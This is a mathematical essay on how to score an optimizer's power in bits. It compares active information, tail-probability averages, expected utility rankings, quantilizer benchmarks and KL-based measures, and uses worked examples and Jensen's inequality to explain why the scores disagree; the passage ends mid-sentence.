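Many people who run an optimizer repeatedly have a standard in mind already, such as a bridge that carries the load or a proof that checks. They can ignore everything about a run except whether it met the standard. If a random outcome meets it with probability $t$, and the optimizer meets it in a share $s$ of runs, the score is

$$\log_2 \frac{s}{t} = \log_2\frac{1}{t} - \log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

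The first term is the difficulty of the target in bits. The second is a deduction for unreliability, which is zero when every run succeeds. Here too the logarithm has to come after the averaging, because $s$ is the average of a quantity that is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and a single miss would make an average of logarithms infinite.

In the literature on search algorithms, this score is called "active information". In an early source, *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) argue that a search does no better than random search on average unless it uses information about the particular problem. Dembski is an influential figure in the intelligent design movement, as Erik (2007) points out in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, but the ratio is ordinary probability and can be used without accepting that movement's conclusions.

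*The Famine of Forte* (2016) interprets a gain of 10 bits as doing as well as random sampling from a space 1,024 times smaller. It also shows that, for any fixed problem, at most a fraction $2^{-b}$ of possible search strategies can gain $b$ bits or more. High scores are therefore rare among strategies for much the same reason that high-scoring outcomes are rare among random draws.

Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, note that the score is also a log likelihood ratio for someone who learns only that a run hit the target. Unlike Yudkowsky's bits, it therefore depends on how likely the optimizer is to succeed. If the target is the lucky selector's one-in-a-trillion outcome, then $s = 0.1$, $t = 2^{-40}$ and the score is 36.7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the earlier factor of about a hundred billion. A process that draws at random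 has $s = t$ and scores zero on every target, so there is no noise to subtract.

The weakness is that everything depends on the target:

| Baseline probability of the target, $t$ | Steady controller | Lucky selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.38 bits |
| 1/1,024 | minus infinity | 6.7 bits |
| $2^{-40}$ | minus infinity | 36.7 bits |

The steady controller wins whenever it can reach the target and loses otherwise. The score also doesn't depend on how far a run overshoots or falls short of the target. When $t = 1/4$, a machine that ended every run at a one-in-a-trillion outcome would score the same 2 bits as the controller. When $t = 1/1000$, a process that always reached $q = 1/999$ would score minus infinity, the same as one that always reached the worst possible state. Both would rank below a process that draws outcomes at random.

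Whoever sets the target must also do so before seeing the results. With one run, the target that gives the highest score is everything at least as good as the outcome, which makes $s = 1$ and gives back Yudkowsky's bits for that run. If someone picks the cutoff that makes the observed $\log_2(s/t)$ as large as possible, a process that only draws at random will appear to score at least 1 bit half the time, and 1.44 bits on average, no matter how many runs there are. This happens because one can always place the cutoff just below the few best results, which are often slightly better than expected from that many random draws.

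Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer describe two legitimate sources for a target. It can come from prior knowledge of what counts as a good outcome, or from the result of an earlier, independent search, which the new search then has to match. If that earlier search is a single draw from the baseline, the arrangement is almost exactly the contest with a random opponent. The difference is only in who wins a tie. For continuous outcomes, writing $s(t)$ for the success probability on a target of baseline probability $t$,

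$$\mathbb{E}_a[q] = 1 - \int_0^1 s(t)\,dt$$

Averaging $q$ therefore averages over all targets, so there is no need to choose one. But it weights all values of $t$ equally, so half of the weight goes to targets that chance would hit more than half the time, and only a thousandth goes to targets that chance would hit less than one time in a thousand. Someone who built an optimizer for very hard problems may find this an odd way to judge it.

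### What failures cost

Suppose a process ends a share $f$ of its runs in the worst possible state, where $q = 1$. Those runs alone contribute $f$ to the mean of $q$, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero. So

$$-\log_2 \mathbb{E}_a[q] \le \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

however rare the successes are. A process that fails completely in 10% of runs can't score more than 3.3 bits, and one that fails in 1% can't score more than 6.6. To score 40 bits, a process has to fail completely in fewer than one run in a trillion.

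When the bad runs are ordinary random draws, the ceiling is 1 bit higher, so the lucky selector scores 1.15 bits instead of 0.15. That is practically at the ceiling. A win over a random opponent counts the same whether the margin is narrow or enormous, so if the selector's one-in-a-trillion hits were only one-in-a-thousand hits, its score would fall by less than a thousandth of a bit.

Someone in charge of a dangerous machine would probably want this, but it gives strange results when failures do little harm. If a safe-cracker opens one vault in ten, each vault has a million equally likely combinations, and a failed attempt leaves it shut, then a shut vault is the worst outcome. The mean of $q$ is therefore 0.9 and the score is 0.15 bits. Dialing one combination at random scores practically zero, so the safe-cracker appears barely better than chance. The expected score, which averages the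 logarithms instead, is 2 bits. With an open vault as the target, $\log_2(s/t)$ is 16.6 bits, because the difficulty is 19.9 bits and failing nine times in ten subtracts only 3.3.

The low score accurately forecasts one contest, since the random dialler will nearly always tie with a safe-cracker who has failed, and ties go to the opponent. It is misleading when someone can try again and keep the best result. If 29 attempts by the lucky selector count as one run, the chance that all of them miss is about 5%, and even then the best of 29 random draws is usually quite good. So the mean of $q$ falls to about 0.0016, and the score rises from 1.15 bits to 9.3. The steady controller's score stays at 2 bits when its attempts are grouped in the same way.

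## The case for ranking the whole behaviour first

Grouping 29 attempts of the lucky selector into one run raised its score because only the best attempt then counted. The score would have been different if the total or the worst attempt had counted. Scoring a series of runs therefore requires a way to rank whole series, and some people prefer to choose that ranking first. They rank an optimizer's whole behaviour, usually by its expected utility, and then ask how improbable a behaviour at least that good would be.

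Yudkowsky sketched this approach in the sixth remark in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Someone who can calculate a plan's expected utility can ask how improbably high that utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. Suppose a gardener knows the average harvest from each of sixteen watering schedules, and a random choice is equally likely to pick any of them. The schedule with the second-best average scores $\log_2(16/2) = 3$ bits. One dry summer doesn't change the score, because the average already includes dry summers.

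It matters that the comparison is with other plans rather than single outcomes. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes taking the expected utility after optimization and asking how rare a single outcome with at least that utility was beforehand. If utilities follow a bell curve under the baseline and the optimizer averages one standard deviation above the mean, the score is about 2.7 bits. Someone replied that this is Yudkowsky's definition, and the commenter agreed, but the two measures agree only for a process that gets the same utility every time. A process that lands three standard deviations above the mean in half its runs and one below it in the rest also scores 2.7 bits by the commenter's method, but averaging Yudkowsky's score over its runs gives 4.9 bits.

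The proposal fails when the only valuable outcome is rare. If a one-in-a-trillion outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, a process that only draws from the baseline has an expected utility of $2^{-40}$. This is slightly above zero, and only the rare outcome has a utility that high, so the process scores 40 bits without doing any optimization. Comparing its average utility with the averages of other plans removes this error.

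A measure over plans also handles an example from the same discussion, in which an agent has two buttons. One produces the best possible world and the other produces a taco. If every possible state of the world is equally likely under the baseline, pressing the better button scores an enormous number of bits, although both buttons are equally easy to press. Under a measure over plans, it scores 1 bit because it is a choice between two equally likely plans.

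### A repeated game

levin tests the C-score on a game in which a player picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as utility. The player picks 8 in every round, and the total decides how good a series is. In one round, three of the ten choices are at least as good. In two rounds, 15 of the 100 possible pairs add up to at least 16.

| Rounds | Share of series with at least as high a total | Total bits | Bits per round |
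|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/10 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 15/100 | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 84/1,000 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 495/10,000 | 4.34 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.28% | 8.47 | 0.85 |
| 100 | about $10^{-19}$ | 64 | 0.64 |

levin calls this a paradox. The player finds a decent number once and repeats it, and the score grows without limit, though the player hardly seems to become a better optimizer. Dividing by the number of runs solved the same problem for the puzzle machine, but here the score per round isn't constant.

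The score per round falls because a longer series has more ways to match the total of a row of 8s. For example, a random player can make up for a 5 with a 10 and a 9. Cramér's theorem, a standard result about averages of independent draws, implies that the probability of averaging at least 8 shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. The rate is the smallest KL from the baseline of any distribution with an average of 8. That distribution picks 10 about 31% of the time and each lower number about 0.69 times as often as the one above it. Its KL is 0.597 bits, so the score per round falls toward 0.60.

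The puzzle solver's total of 7 bits comes from a stricter rule, which requires *every* round to be at least as good. Bits add up exactly under this rule. Two rounds have a probability of $9/100$, or 3.47 bits, and the score per round stays at 1.74 however long the game lasts. But the rule doesn't count a 10 followed by a 7 as at least as good as two 8s, even though the 10 and 7 earn more in total. It suits someone who needs each run to meet a standard, such as an engineer inspecting parachutes, better than someone who only wants a high total.

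Adding scores across rounds also requires the baseline's rounds to be independent. If a random player chooses one number and repeats it, two 8s have a tail probability of $3/10$, the same as one 8, so the second round adds nothing to the score. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Gietelink Oldenziel gave a version of Shannon's mutual information that measures this kind of overlap between two parts of an outcome. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later called sequences of optimization events the most interesting direction for future work, and thought it natural to ask that amounts of optimization add up as Shannon's do. Based on the game, this seems to conflict with judging a series by its total utility, at least if the score is a tail probability.

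### Random programs as the baseline

Kosoy suggested random programs as opponents partly in reply to this game. The program that always picks 9 has some fixed probability, and it beats the player in a game of any length. If its probability is one in a million, the player can never score more than 20 bits.

A smaller baseline shows the same effect. Suppose half of all random players make a new choice each round and the other half repeat their first choice. Three in ten of the repeaters do at least as well as the player in every game, so the tail probability is always at least 15% and the total is at most 2.74 bits.

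A bounded total agrees with another of Yudkowsky's remarks, that a person who sees an obvious program for producing many solutions won't find them more impressive in total than the writing of the program. But it also means that the average score per round tends to zero as the rounds increase. The total then measures how hard the behaviour is to specify rather than how much work the optimizer does each round.

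*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, recommends the same kind of baseline for a very general score. It uses a universal prior, which covers all programs and gives simpler ones more weight, so a goal that only complicated policies can achieve requires more bits. Kosoy commented on the post that Yudkowsky's definition with this prior is essentially the same as Kosoy's own definition of goal-directed intelligence, if the utility function and the prior over environments stay fixed.

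Kosoy's definition scores a behaviour by roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that gets at least as much expected utility. If each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, that shortest program often has much of the combined weight of all programs that do at least as well, so the two definitions nearly agree.

When the utility function isn't known, Kosoy searches for the utility function and prior that give the highest score, and subtracts the bits needed to describe them. Without the subtraction, any behaviour would look optimal, because some utility function rewards exactly that behaviour. Describing such a function takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, so the subtraction brings the score close to zero. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy interprets a later version of the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute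 to its agency. Several similar formulas exist, and Kosoy left open whether they agree to within a constant.

A policy's simplicity can be an odd measure of its difficulty. A commenter on the strategy-stealing post points out that a policy becomes simple under the universal prior if somebody in a very simple universe writes it down in a prominent place, even if it takes trillions of pages of code. The unbounded score also doesn't account for computing time, so a short program that searches every possible plan counts as simple even if no real computer could finish the search. Kosoy expects to replace the prior with one that accounts for computing resources.

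### Matching a benchmark

The strategy-stealing post has another idea that works with an ordinary baseline. A *quantilizer* with fraction $f$ picks at random from the best $f$ of the baseline distribution. To score an optimizer, find the largest $f$ whose quantilizer has at least as much expected utility, and take $-\log_2 f$. (The post asks for the smallest fraction, but it must mean the largest, because shrinking the fraction never makes a quantilizer worse.)

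The player who always picks 8 scores 1 bit in a single round, because a random pick from the top half, 6 to 10, also averages 8. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1.74 bits, because only three of the ten numbers are at least as high as 8. But a random pick from those three averages 9, which is more than the player's 8.

Quantilizers make it easy to see what the earlier ways of combining runs assume about utility. With continuous outcomes, a quantilizer's $q$ is uniform between 0 and $f$, so its expected utility is simple to calculate:

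- If an outcome's utility is its bits, the quantilizer averages $\log_2(1/f) + 1.44$. An optimizer with the same average has a score equal to its expected bits minus 1.44.
- If the utility is $1-q$, the share of random outcomes that are worse, the quantilizer's mean $q$ is $f/2$. A matching optimizer scores $-\log_2 \mathbb{E}_a[q] - 1$.
- If the utility is 1 for hitting a target of baseline probability $t$ and 0 for missing it, the quantilizer succeeds with probability $t/f$ as long as $f \geq t$. An optimizer that succeeds in a share $s$ of runs scores $\log_2(s/t)$.

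| Utility of an outcome | Steady controller | Lucky selector |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log_2 q$ | 0.56 bits | 3.86 bits |
| $1-q$ | 1.00 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Target with $t = 1/4$ | 2.00 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Target with $t = 2^{-40}$ | 0 bits | 36.7 bits |

Apart from a constant for the chance score, these are the expected bits, the mean tail probability and the active information described earlier. The zero replaces minus infinity because the full baseline is already better than a process that never hits. Averaging bits treats every halving of $q$ as equally valuable, while averaging $q$ treats every percentile as equally valuable. So the methods can disagree simply because they use different utilities, even if they share a theory of optimization.

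### Six requirements

A few months after *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what they wanted from a measure that uses utilities. It should meet six formal requirements:

1. It changes continuously with the baseline, the optimizer's behaviour and the utilities.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it.
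4. It is zero when expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
6. It is linear in mixtures.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, and in particular not to be expected utility under another name. They then proved that the six requirements rule out almost everything else. By linearity, the measure must be an average of scores for single outcomes. By the fifth requirement, that average must rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on choice between gambles, implies that two sets of numbers can do this only if they are the same up to a positive scale factor and a constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant, which leaves

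$$\text{score}(a) = c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_a[u] - \mathbb{E}_0[u]\big)$$

where $c$ may depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on what the optimizer does.

The authors call this moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure, since a clever choice of $c$ might still give one. One such choice, at least when the baseline's utilities vary, is to count standard deviations of improvement over the baseline, as suggested in the comments on their earlier post. In the three-outcome example, this gives the reliable process 0.39 and the coin flipper −0.20. The score seems sensible, but it ranks processes the same way expected utility does.

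The fifth requirement alone forces the ranking to follow expected utility. Linearity adds only that equal gains in utility must produce equal gains in score. Expected bits are linear, but they fail the fourth and fifth requirements, and also the first. If the middle outcome's utility rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score for reaching the best outcome stays at 1.585 bits until the two outcomes tie, then drops to 0.585.

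Not everyone accepts the fifth requirement. One reader compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, and asked why the robbery should take less optimization if the job pays better. The reply was that it is very reasonable to measure difficulty instead of desirability, but that people may want to give credit only for *useful* optimization. This is probably the main disagreement between those who score outcomes and those who rank behaviour by expected utility.

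### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed a measure that keeps the first five requirements and gives up linearity. It treats KL as the amount by which an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal. An optimizer that raises expected utility gets credit for the smallest disturbance of the baseline $P$ that would do at least as well:

$$\min_{P'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{P'}[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_a[u]} \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P')$$

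The average in this KL is taken over the baseline, not over the optimizer's runs as before. Any disturbance beyond the minimum adds nothing to the score. If expected utility falls, the score is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the baseline's level.

In the three-outcome example, the reliable process has an expected utility of 3. The smallest change to the baseline that gives this expected utility is to reach the worst outcome a sixth of the time, the middle one a third of the time and the best one half the time. That change measures 0.14 bits. The coin flipper's expected utility of 2 is below the baseline's 2.33, so it counts as −0.02 bits of optimization.

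An example with two equally likely outcomes shows that the measure isn't linear. A process that reaches the better outcome in 90% of runs scores 0.74 bits, and chance scores zero. A device that tosses a hidden coin to choose between that process and chance reaches the better outcome in 70% of runs. If the measure were linear, the device would score 0.37 bits, but it scores only 0.13. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information, because the whole behaviour has a score but single runs don't. Two laboratories can still combine their records, but they have to pool the utilities and recalculate the score.

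The direction of the KL makes a large difference to the total. A player who picks 10 throughout five series in nine and picks at random throughout the others averages 8 per round, the same as the player who always picks 8. In Garrabrant's direction, which averages over the baseline, that mixed behaviour is at most $\log_2(9/4) = 1.17$ bits from the baseline, so the steady player's total can't exceed 1.17 bits however many rounds there are. If the average runs over the altered behaviour instead, the smallest KL is 0.597 bits per round, which is Cramér's limit again, and the total grows in exact proportion to the number of rounds.

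The lucky selector shows the same contrast. When only the one-in-a-trillion outcome has any value, Garrabrant's measure gives the selector 0.15 bits, and the reversed version gives it 3.5. If the selector hit every time, the reversed version would give 40 bits, but Garrabrant's measure would be infinite because the selector would never produce the baseline's other outcomes. The reversed version seems better for measuring how hard something is to achieve, since it gives a perfect optimizer exactly the bits of the target. Garrabrant's measure is more sensitive to the failures that remain.

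*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reaches a similar quantity through prediction. It scores a decision by how well we can predict it if we assume that it optimizes a given utility function. The predictions come from the most random policy at each level of expected utility. For a single pick of 8, the policy that predicts best is the tilted distribution from the repeated game. It gives 8 a probability of 15.1% instead of 10%, so the score is $\log_2 1.51$, which is again 0.60 bits.

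### Can an ordering be enough?

All of these scores need utilities, and most also need a measure over plans or a baseline. Altair supports the view that only agents need utilities by citing two processes that involve no choice between gambles. Gradient descent follows a slope, and natural selection generates mutations, some of which die out. Neither process requires a measure of how much better one state is than another.

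That may be right about the processes themselves, but a person who compares two unreliable optimizers is comparing gambles, even if neither optimizer ever compares gambles itself. The agents A1 and A2 from *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* are an example.

An ordering is enough to compare two optimizers when one is at least as likely as the other to meet any given standard, because that optimizer then has at least as much expected utility for any utilities that respect the ordering. A1 and A2 don't meet this condition, because A1 is more likely to reach the best state and A2 is more likely to reach at least the second-best. The lucky selector and the steady controller don't meet it either.

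The measure over plans is less of a problem for ranking. It determines how many bits separate two plans, and a coarse measure can make them tie, but it can't put a plan with lower expected utility ahead of one with higher expected utility. Ranking the two invented processes requires only one number beyond the ordering, the value of the lucky selector's rare outcome. On a scale where a random outcome is worth 0 on average and the steady controller's outcome is worth 1, the lucky selector is better if its rare outcome is worth more than 10.

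## Why the averages disagree: spread between runs and rare extreme runs

Each way of averaging implicitly assigns a value to the lucky selector's rare outcome. On the scale where that outcome must be worth more than 10 for the lucky selector to win, it is worth about 69 if value is measured in bits, and almost exactly 2 if value is the share of random outcomes that are worse. So the lucky selector beats the steady controller on expected bits but loses to it on mean tail probability. Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, explains why the two scores differ, and the size of the gap depends on how much the runs vary.

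### The order of the three scores

Draw the graph of $-\log_2 q$ and join any two of its points with a straight line. Between those points the line lies above the curve, which makes the function convex. Jensen's inequality states that for any convex function $f$,

$$f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

With $f = -\log_2$ and $X = q$, this means that minus the logarithm of the mean tail probability never exceeds the expected bits. With $X = 1/q$, it becomes $-\log_2 \mathbb{E}[1/q] \le \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q]$, and changing the signs turns the inequality round. Together,

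$$-\log_2 \mathbb{E}_a[q] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_a[-\log_2 q] \;\le\; \log_2 \mathbb{E}_a[1/q]$$

The three scores are equal only when $q$ is the same in every run.

This order holds for every optimizer, but the two averages can still rank a pair of optimizers differently because the Jensen gap, the difference between the average of the logarithm and the logarithm of the average, varies between optimizers. If A averages one bit more than B but its gap is two bits wider, A trails B by one bit when the mean tail probability is converted to bits.

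### One family of scores

All three scores come from a single formula with an adjustable number $r$:

$$S_r = -\frac{1}{r}\log_2 \mathbb{E}_a[q^r]$$

Setting $r = 1$ gives the mean tail probability score, and $r = -1$ gives the logarithm of the mean reciprocal. The formula is undefined at $r = 0$, but when $r$ is close to zero, $q^r$ is approximately 1 minus the product of $r \ln 2$ and the run's bits, so $S_r$ approaches the expected bits as $r$ approaches zero.

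Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, study the same family for p-values, in the form $(\mathbb{E}[q^r])^{1/r}$. $S_r$ is minus the logarithm of that average. The average never falls as $r$ rises, so $S_r$ never rises, and the order of the three scores is a special case. An optimizer that ends half its runs at $q = 1/8$ and half at $q = 1/2$ shows the whole range:

| $r$ | What the score averages | Score |
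|---|---|---|
| toward $+\infty$ | the worst run alone | 1 |
| 1 | $q$ | 1.68 |
| toward 0 | bits | 2 |
| −1 | $1/q$ | 2.32 |
| toward $-\infty$ | the best run alone | 3 |

The two extremes do not depend on how often each score occurs. One complete failure in a billion runs brings the worst-run score to zero. Between the extremes, $r$ controls how much weight poor runs get compared with good ones.

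### How spread widens the gap

When the runs don't differ much, a short calculation gives the size of the gap. Let $\mu$ be the expected bits, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the bits, and $d$ the amount by which a run's bits exceed $\mu$.

1. Since $q = 2^{-\mu - d}$, the mean tail probability is $2^{-\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[2^{-d}]$.
2. For small $d$, $2^{-d} \approx 1 - d\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d \ln 2)^2$.
3. The average of $d$ is zero and the average of $d^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so $\mathbb{E}[2^{-d}] \approx 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 2)^2\sigma^2$.
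4. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm gives

$$-\log_2 \mathbb{E}_a[q] \approx \mu - \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

The gap is therefore about 0.35 times the variance. For the optimizer in the table, the variance is 1, so the predicted gap is 0.35 bits, and the true gap is 0.32 bits. For other values of $r$, the same steps give $S_r \approx \mu - \tfrac{1}{2} r \sigma^2 \ln 2$.

An unreliable optimizer can thus average one bit more than a steady one and still do worse on the mean tail probability if the variance of its bits is more than about 2.9 (a standard deviation of 1.7 bits). That isn't much spread, since a process that only draws at random already has a standard deviation of 1.44 bits.

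The formula is exact when the bits follow a bell curve. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a family of averages that includes this one. Suppose an optimizer averages 20 bits with a standard deviation of 4. (Bits can't be negative, so the curve is only approximate, but this matters little so far from zero.) Its mean tail probability score is then about 14.5 bits. Runs scoring around 9 bits contribute most to the mean of $q$, but only about one run in 360 scores that low or lower. Someone who measured this optimizer over a hundred runs would probably see no such run and so would overestimate the score.

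The formula is less accurate for lopsided distributions. With a large number of draws, the bits of a best-of-$n$ selector have a variance of about 3.4, so the formula gives a gap of 1.19 bits, while the true gap is 0.83. The formula overestimates the gap because unusually good runs raise the variance but barely change the mean of $q$, since $q$ is already close to zero in those runs. The approximation fails for the lucky selector, whose bits have a variance of about 136. The formula gives a gap of 47 bits, but the gap can't exceed 5.3 bits, because the selector averages 5.3 bits and no score in the family can be negative. The true gap is 4.1 bits.

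### Scores for the two processes

The lucky selector's scores depend partly on what happens when it misses, so the table also includes a version that ends every miss in the worst possible state. It includes random draws from a continuous baseline for comparison. The last two rows use targets fixed in advance, and in them $s$ is the success probability and $t$ is the baseline probability of the target.

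| Score, in bits | Steady controller | Lucky selector, random misses | Lucky selector, worst misses | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log_2$ of mean $q$ | 2 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Expected bits | 2 | 5.30 | 4 | 1.44 |
| $\log_2$ of mean $1/q$ | 2 | infinite | 36.7 | infinite |
| Median bits | 2 | 1.17 | 0 | 1 |
| $\log_2(s/t)$, $t = 1/4$ | 2 | 0.38 | −1.32 | 0 |
| $\log_2(s/t)$, $t = 2^{-40}$ | minus infinity | 36.7 | 36.7 | 0 |

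Nearly all of the lucky selector's mean $q$ comes from its misses, while three quarters of its expected bits come from its hits. When misses are the worst outcome, nearly all of its mean $1/q$ also comes from hits. That mean is about a tenth of $2^{40}$, which is also the success rate on the rare target divided by the target's baseline probability, so the two scores agree at 36.7 bits.

The mean reciprocal is the average number of baseline draws that random search would need to match a run of the optimizer. For the selector with the worst misses, this is about 110 billion draws per run. Someone who had to make those draws would care about this average, even though nine runs in ten would take only a single draw to match.

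The median ranks the processes in the same order as the mean tail probability, but it depends only on the middle-ranked run. When most runs are misses, that run is a miss, so the scores of the hits don't affect the median. If the selector's hits scored a thousand bits instead of 40, its median would still be 1.17. But if it hit in just over half of its runs, its median would jump to the score of a hit.

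### Break-even points

Suppose a selector scores $N$ bits in a share $s$ of its runs and ends the rest in the worst possible state, where $q = 1$. A steady process scores $k$ bits every time, with $k$ less than $N$. By expected bits, the selector is better when

$$sN > k$$

Its mean tail probability is $(1-s) + s\,2^{-N}$, and it is better by that score when this is less than $2^{-k}$, which means

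$$s > \frac{1 - 2^{-k}}{1 - 2^{-N}} \approx 1 - 2^{-k}$$

By the mean reciprocal, the corresponding condition is $s > (2^k - 1)/(2^N - 1)$. For hits worth 40 bits, the selector needs the following success rates:

| Steady process | By mean $q$ | By expected bits | By mean $1/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 75% | 5% | 1 in 370 billion |
| 10 bits | 99.9% | 25% | 1 in a billion |
| 20 bits | 99.9999% | 50% | 1 in a million |

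With expected bits, doubling the depth makes up for halving the success rate, so a success rate of 10% at 40 bits is as good as 20% at 20 bits. With the mean tail probability, greater depth can make up for very little lost reliability, because $N$ has almost no effect on the condition. A selector that fails in 30% of its runs can never beat one that achieves 2 bits in every run, however improbable its successful outcomes are. The mean reciprocal is at the other extreme, since each extra bit of depth makes up for halving the success rate.

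If the selector's misses are random draws instead of the worst outcome, it needs a lower success rate to overtake the steady controller. That rate is about 1.4% by expected bits and 50% by the mean tail probability.

We can also keep the two original processes and change $r$. Their scores are equal at $r \approx 0.22$, or at $r \approx 0.06$ if the selector's misses are the worst outcome. Both values are much closer to the $r$ that gives expected bits than to the $r$ that gives the mean tail probability, so even a mild extra penalty for poor runs gives the steady controller the better score.

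### When one run dominates the average

The infinite scores in the table come from the heavy tail of $1/q$. For a process that draws at random from a continuous baseline, the probability that $1/q$ exceeds $x$ is $1/x$. This probability falls too slowly for the average of $1/q$ to be finite, because each doubling of $x$ halves the probability of such a run but doubles its contribution to the average.

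Feller (1968) reaches the same result through what he calls the persistence of bad luck. Someone has a bad experience and waits for a friend to have a worse one. If everybody's luck comes independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability that the first $n$ friends all do better is $1/(n+1)$, because the original experience must be the worst of $n+1$. The expected number of friends is the sum of these probabilities, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which is infinite. If the first draw has tail probability $q$, the expected wait for a more extreme one is $1/q$, so averaging over first draws gives the mean of $1/q$.

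A coin game in LibreTexts' *Really Great Expectations* shows how an average can be infinite. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, counts the tails, and then repeats this until a later run of tails is longer than the first. A first run of $k$ tails has probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ and takes an average of $2^{k+1}$ repeats to beat. Each possible length therefore adds 1 to the expected number of repeats, and because there is no limit on the length, the total is infinite.

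Glick points out in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* that the most likely wait for a new record is a single trial, because half the time the second draw beats the first. Yet the average wait is infinite.

Averaging over more runs doesn't make extremely large averages much rarer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive a formula for independent p-values in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*. It implies that the average of $1/q$ over any fixed number of random draws exceeds a very large value $x$ with probability about $1/x$, the same as for a single draw. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of each extreme result but makes it more likely that at least one occurs, and for $1/q$ the two effects cancel.

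Bits behave much better, because taking the logarithm turns the heavy tail into an exponential one. The chance of scoring more than $b$ bits at random is $2^{-b}$, so extreme scores become rare much faster than they grow, and the mean and the variance are both finite. Between bits and reciprocals, the family changes gradually. For random draws from a continuous baseline,

$$S_r = \frac{\log_2(1+r)}{r}$$

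as long as $r$ is above −1. The score is 1 bit at $r = 1$, 1.44 near zero and 2 at $r = -1/2$, and then it climbs to infinity as $r$ approaches −1. The variance of $q^r$ is already infinite at $r = -1/2$, so below that point a finite score can still take a great many runs to estimate.

The mean reciprocal can't distinguish optimizers that share this tail. A best-of-$n$ selector has an infinite mean reciprocal for every $n$, so the best of a thousand draws gets the same score as one draw. A finite baseline makes the score finite, but the score then depends on how finely the baseline divides the best outcomes. Random draws score about 1.4 bits over eight equally likely states and 4.8 bits over $2^{40}$. Over the $2^{40}$ states, the lucky selector scores 36.7 bits whether its misses are random draws or always the worst outcome.

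### Expected bits can be infinite too

The logarithm controls the tail for random draws, but not for every optimizer. The St Petersburg lottery is the classic example of how averages can fail. A player's winnings double each time a coin lands tails, and the game ends when it lands heads. The expected winnings are infinite, and as the statistics blog The Grand Locus (2014) explains, the usual guarantee that averages settle down over many plays doesn't apply.

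An optimizer can have the same problem in bits. Suppose a process scores 2 bits in half of its runs, 4 bits in a quarter, 8 bits in an eighth, and in general $2^k$ bits with probability $2^{-k}$. Each level adds 1 to the expected bits:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\cdot 2^k = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

The mean tail probability, by contrast, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\cdot 2^{-2^k} = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{2048} + \dots \approx 0.141$$

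which is 2.83 bits. By this score, the process is a little better than the steady controller, which seems a fair description of most of its runs. It never does worse than the controller, and half the time it does exactly as well.

Any estimate of this process's expected bits depends on how many runs are averaged. The average grows roughly like the base-2 logarithm of the number of runs, so it is typically about 10 bits higher after a million runs than after a thousand.

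Any real baseline has finitely many levels, which limits the score, but the expected bits for this process then depend mostly on a limit that almost no run reaches. If every run that would score above 1,024 bits scores 1,024 instead, the expected bits come to 11. Raising the limit to about a million bits, the size of a 131-kilobyte file, brings them to 21. The mean tail probability score is 2.83 bits with either limit.

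The score for the mean tail probability can't become infinite in this way, because every imperfect run adds something to the mean of $q$. But very rare failures can dominate the score, and a short record won't contain them.

### A choice about risk

$S_r$ is what economists call a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that someone considers exactly as good as a gamble. Here, the gamble is the number of bits in the optimizer's next run. Mu and colleagues write the family as $\frac{1}{a}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{aX}]$, which equals $S_r$ when $X$ is the bits of a run and $a = -r\ln 2$. They identify it with the preferences of an agent whose aversion to risk stays the same when every outcome shifts by the same amount. A positive $r$ means avoiding risk in bits, a negative $r$ means seeking it, and expected bits are risk-neutral.

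A process that scores 0 or 10 bits with equal probability has a certainty equivalent of 1 bit at $r = 1$, 5 bits near $r = 0$, and 9 bits at $r = -1$, to within a hundredth of a bit. If the possible scores are 20 and 30 bits instead, all three figures rise by exactly 20 bits. The gap between the certainty equivalent and the mean score therefore depends on the spread of the scores, not on their level.

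A similar family in coding theory makes it easier to see what each value of $r$ assumes. Codewords of different lengths have an ordinary average length, but a long codeword may cost more than its length suggests, perhaps because it needs extra storage. Aczél (1974), in *Determination of All Additive Quasiarithmetic Mean Codeword Lengths*, sets the cost of length 0 at zero and the cost of length 1 at one, and lets cost grow linearly or exponentially in between and beyond. Applied to the value of $b$ bits of optimization, the same convention gives

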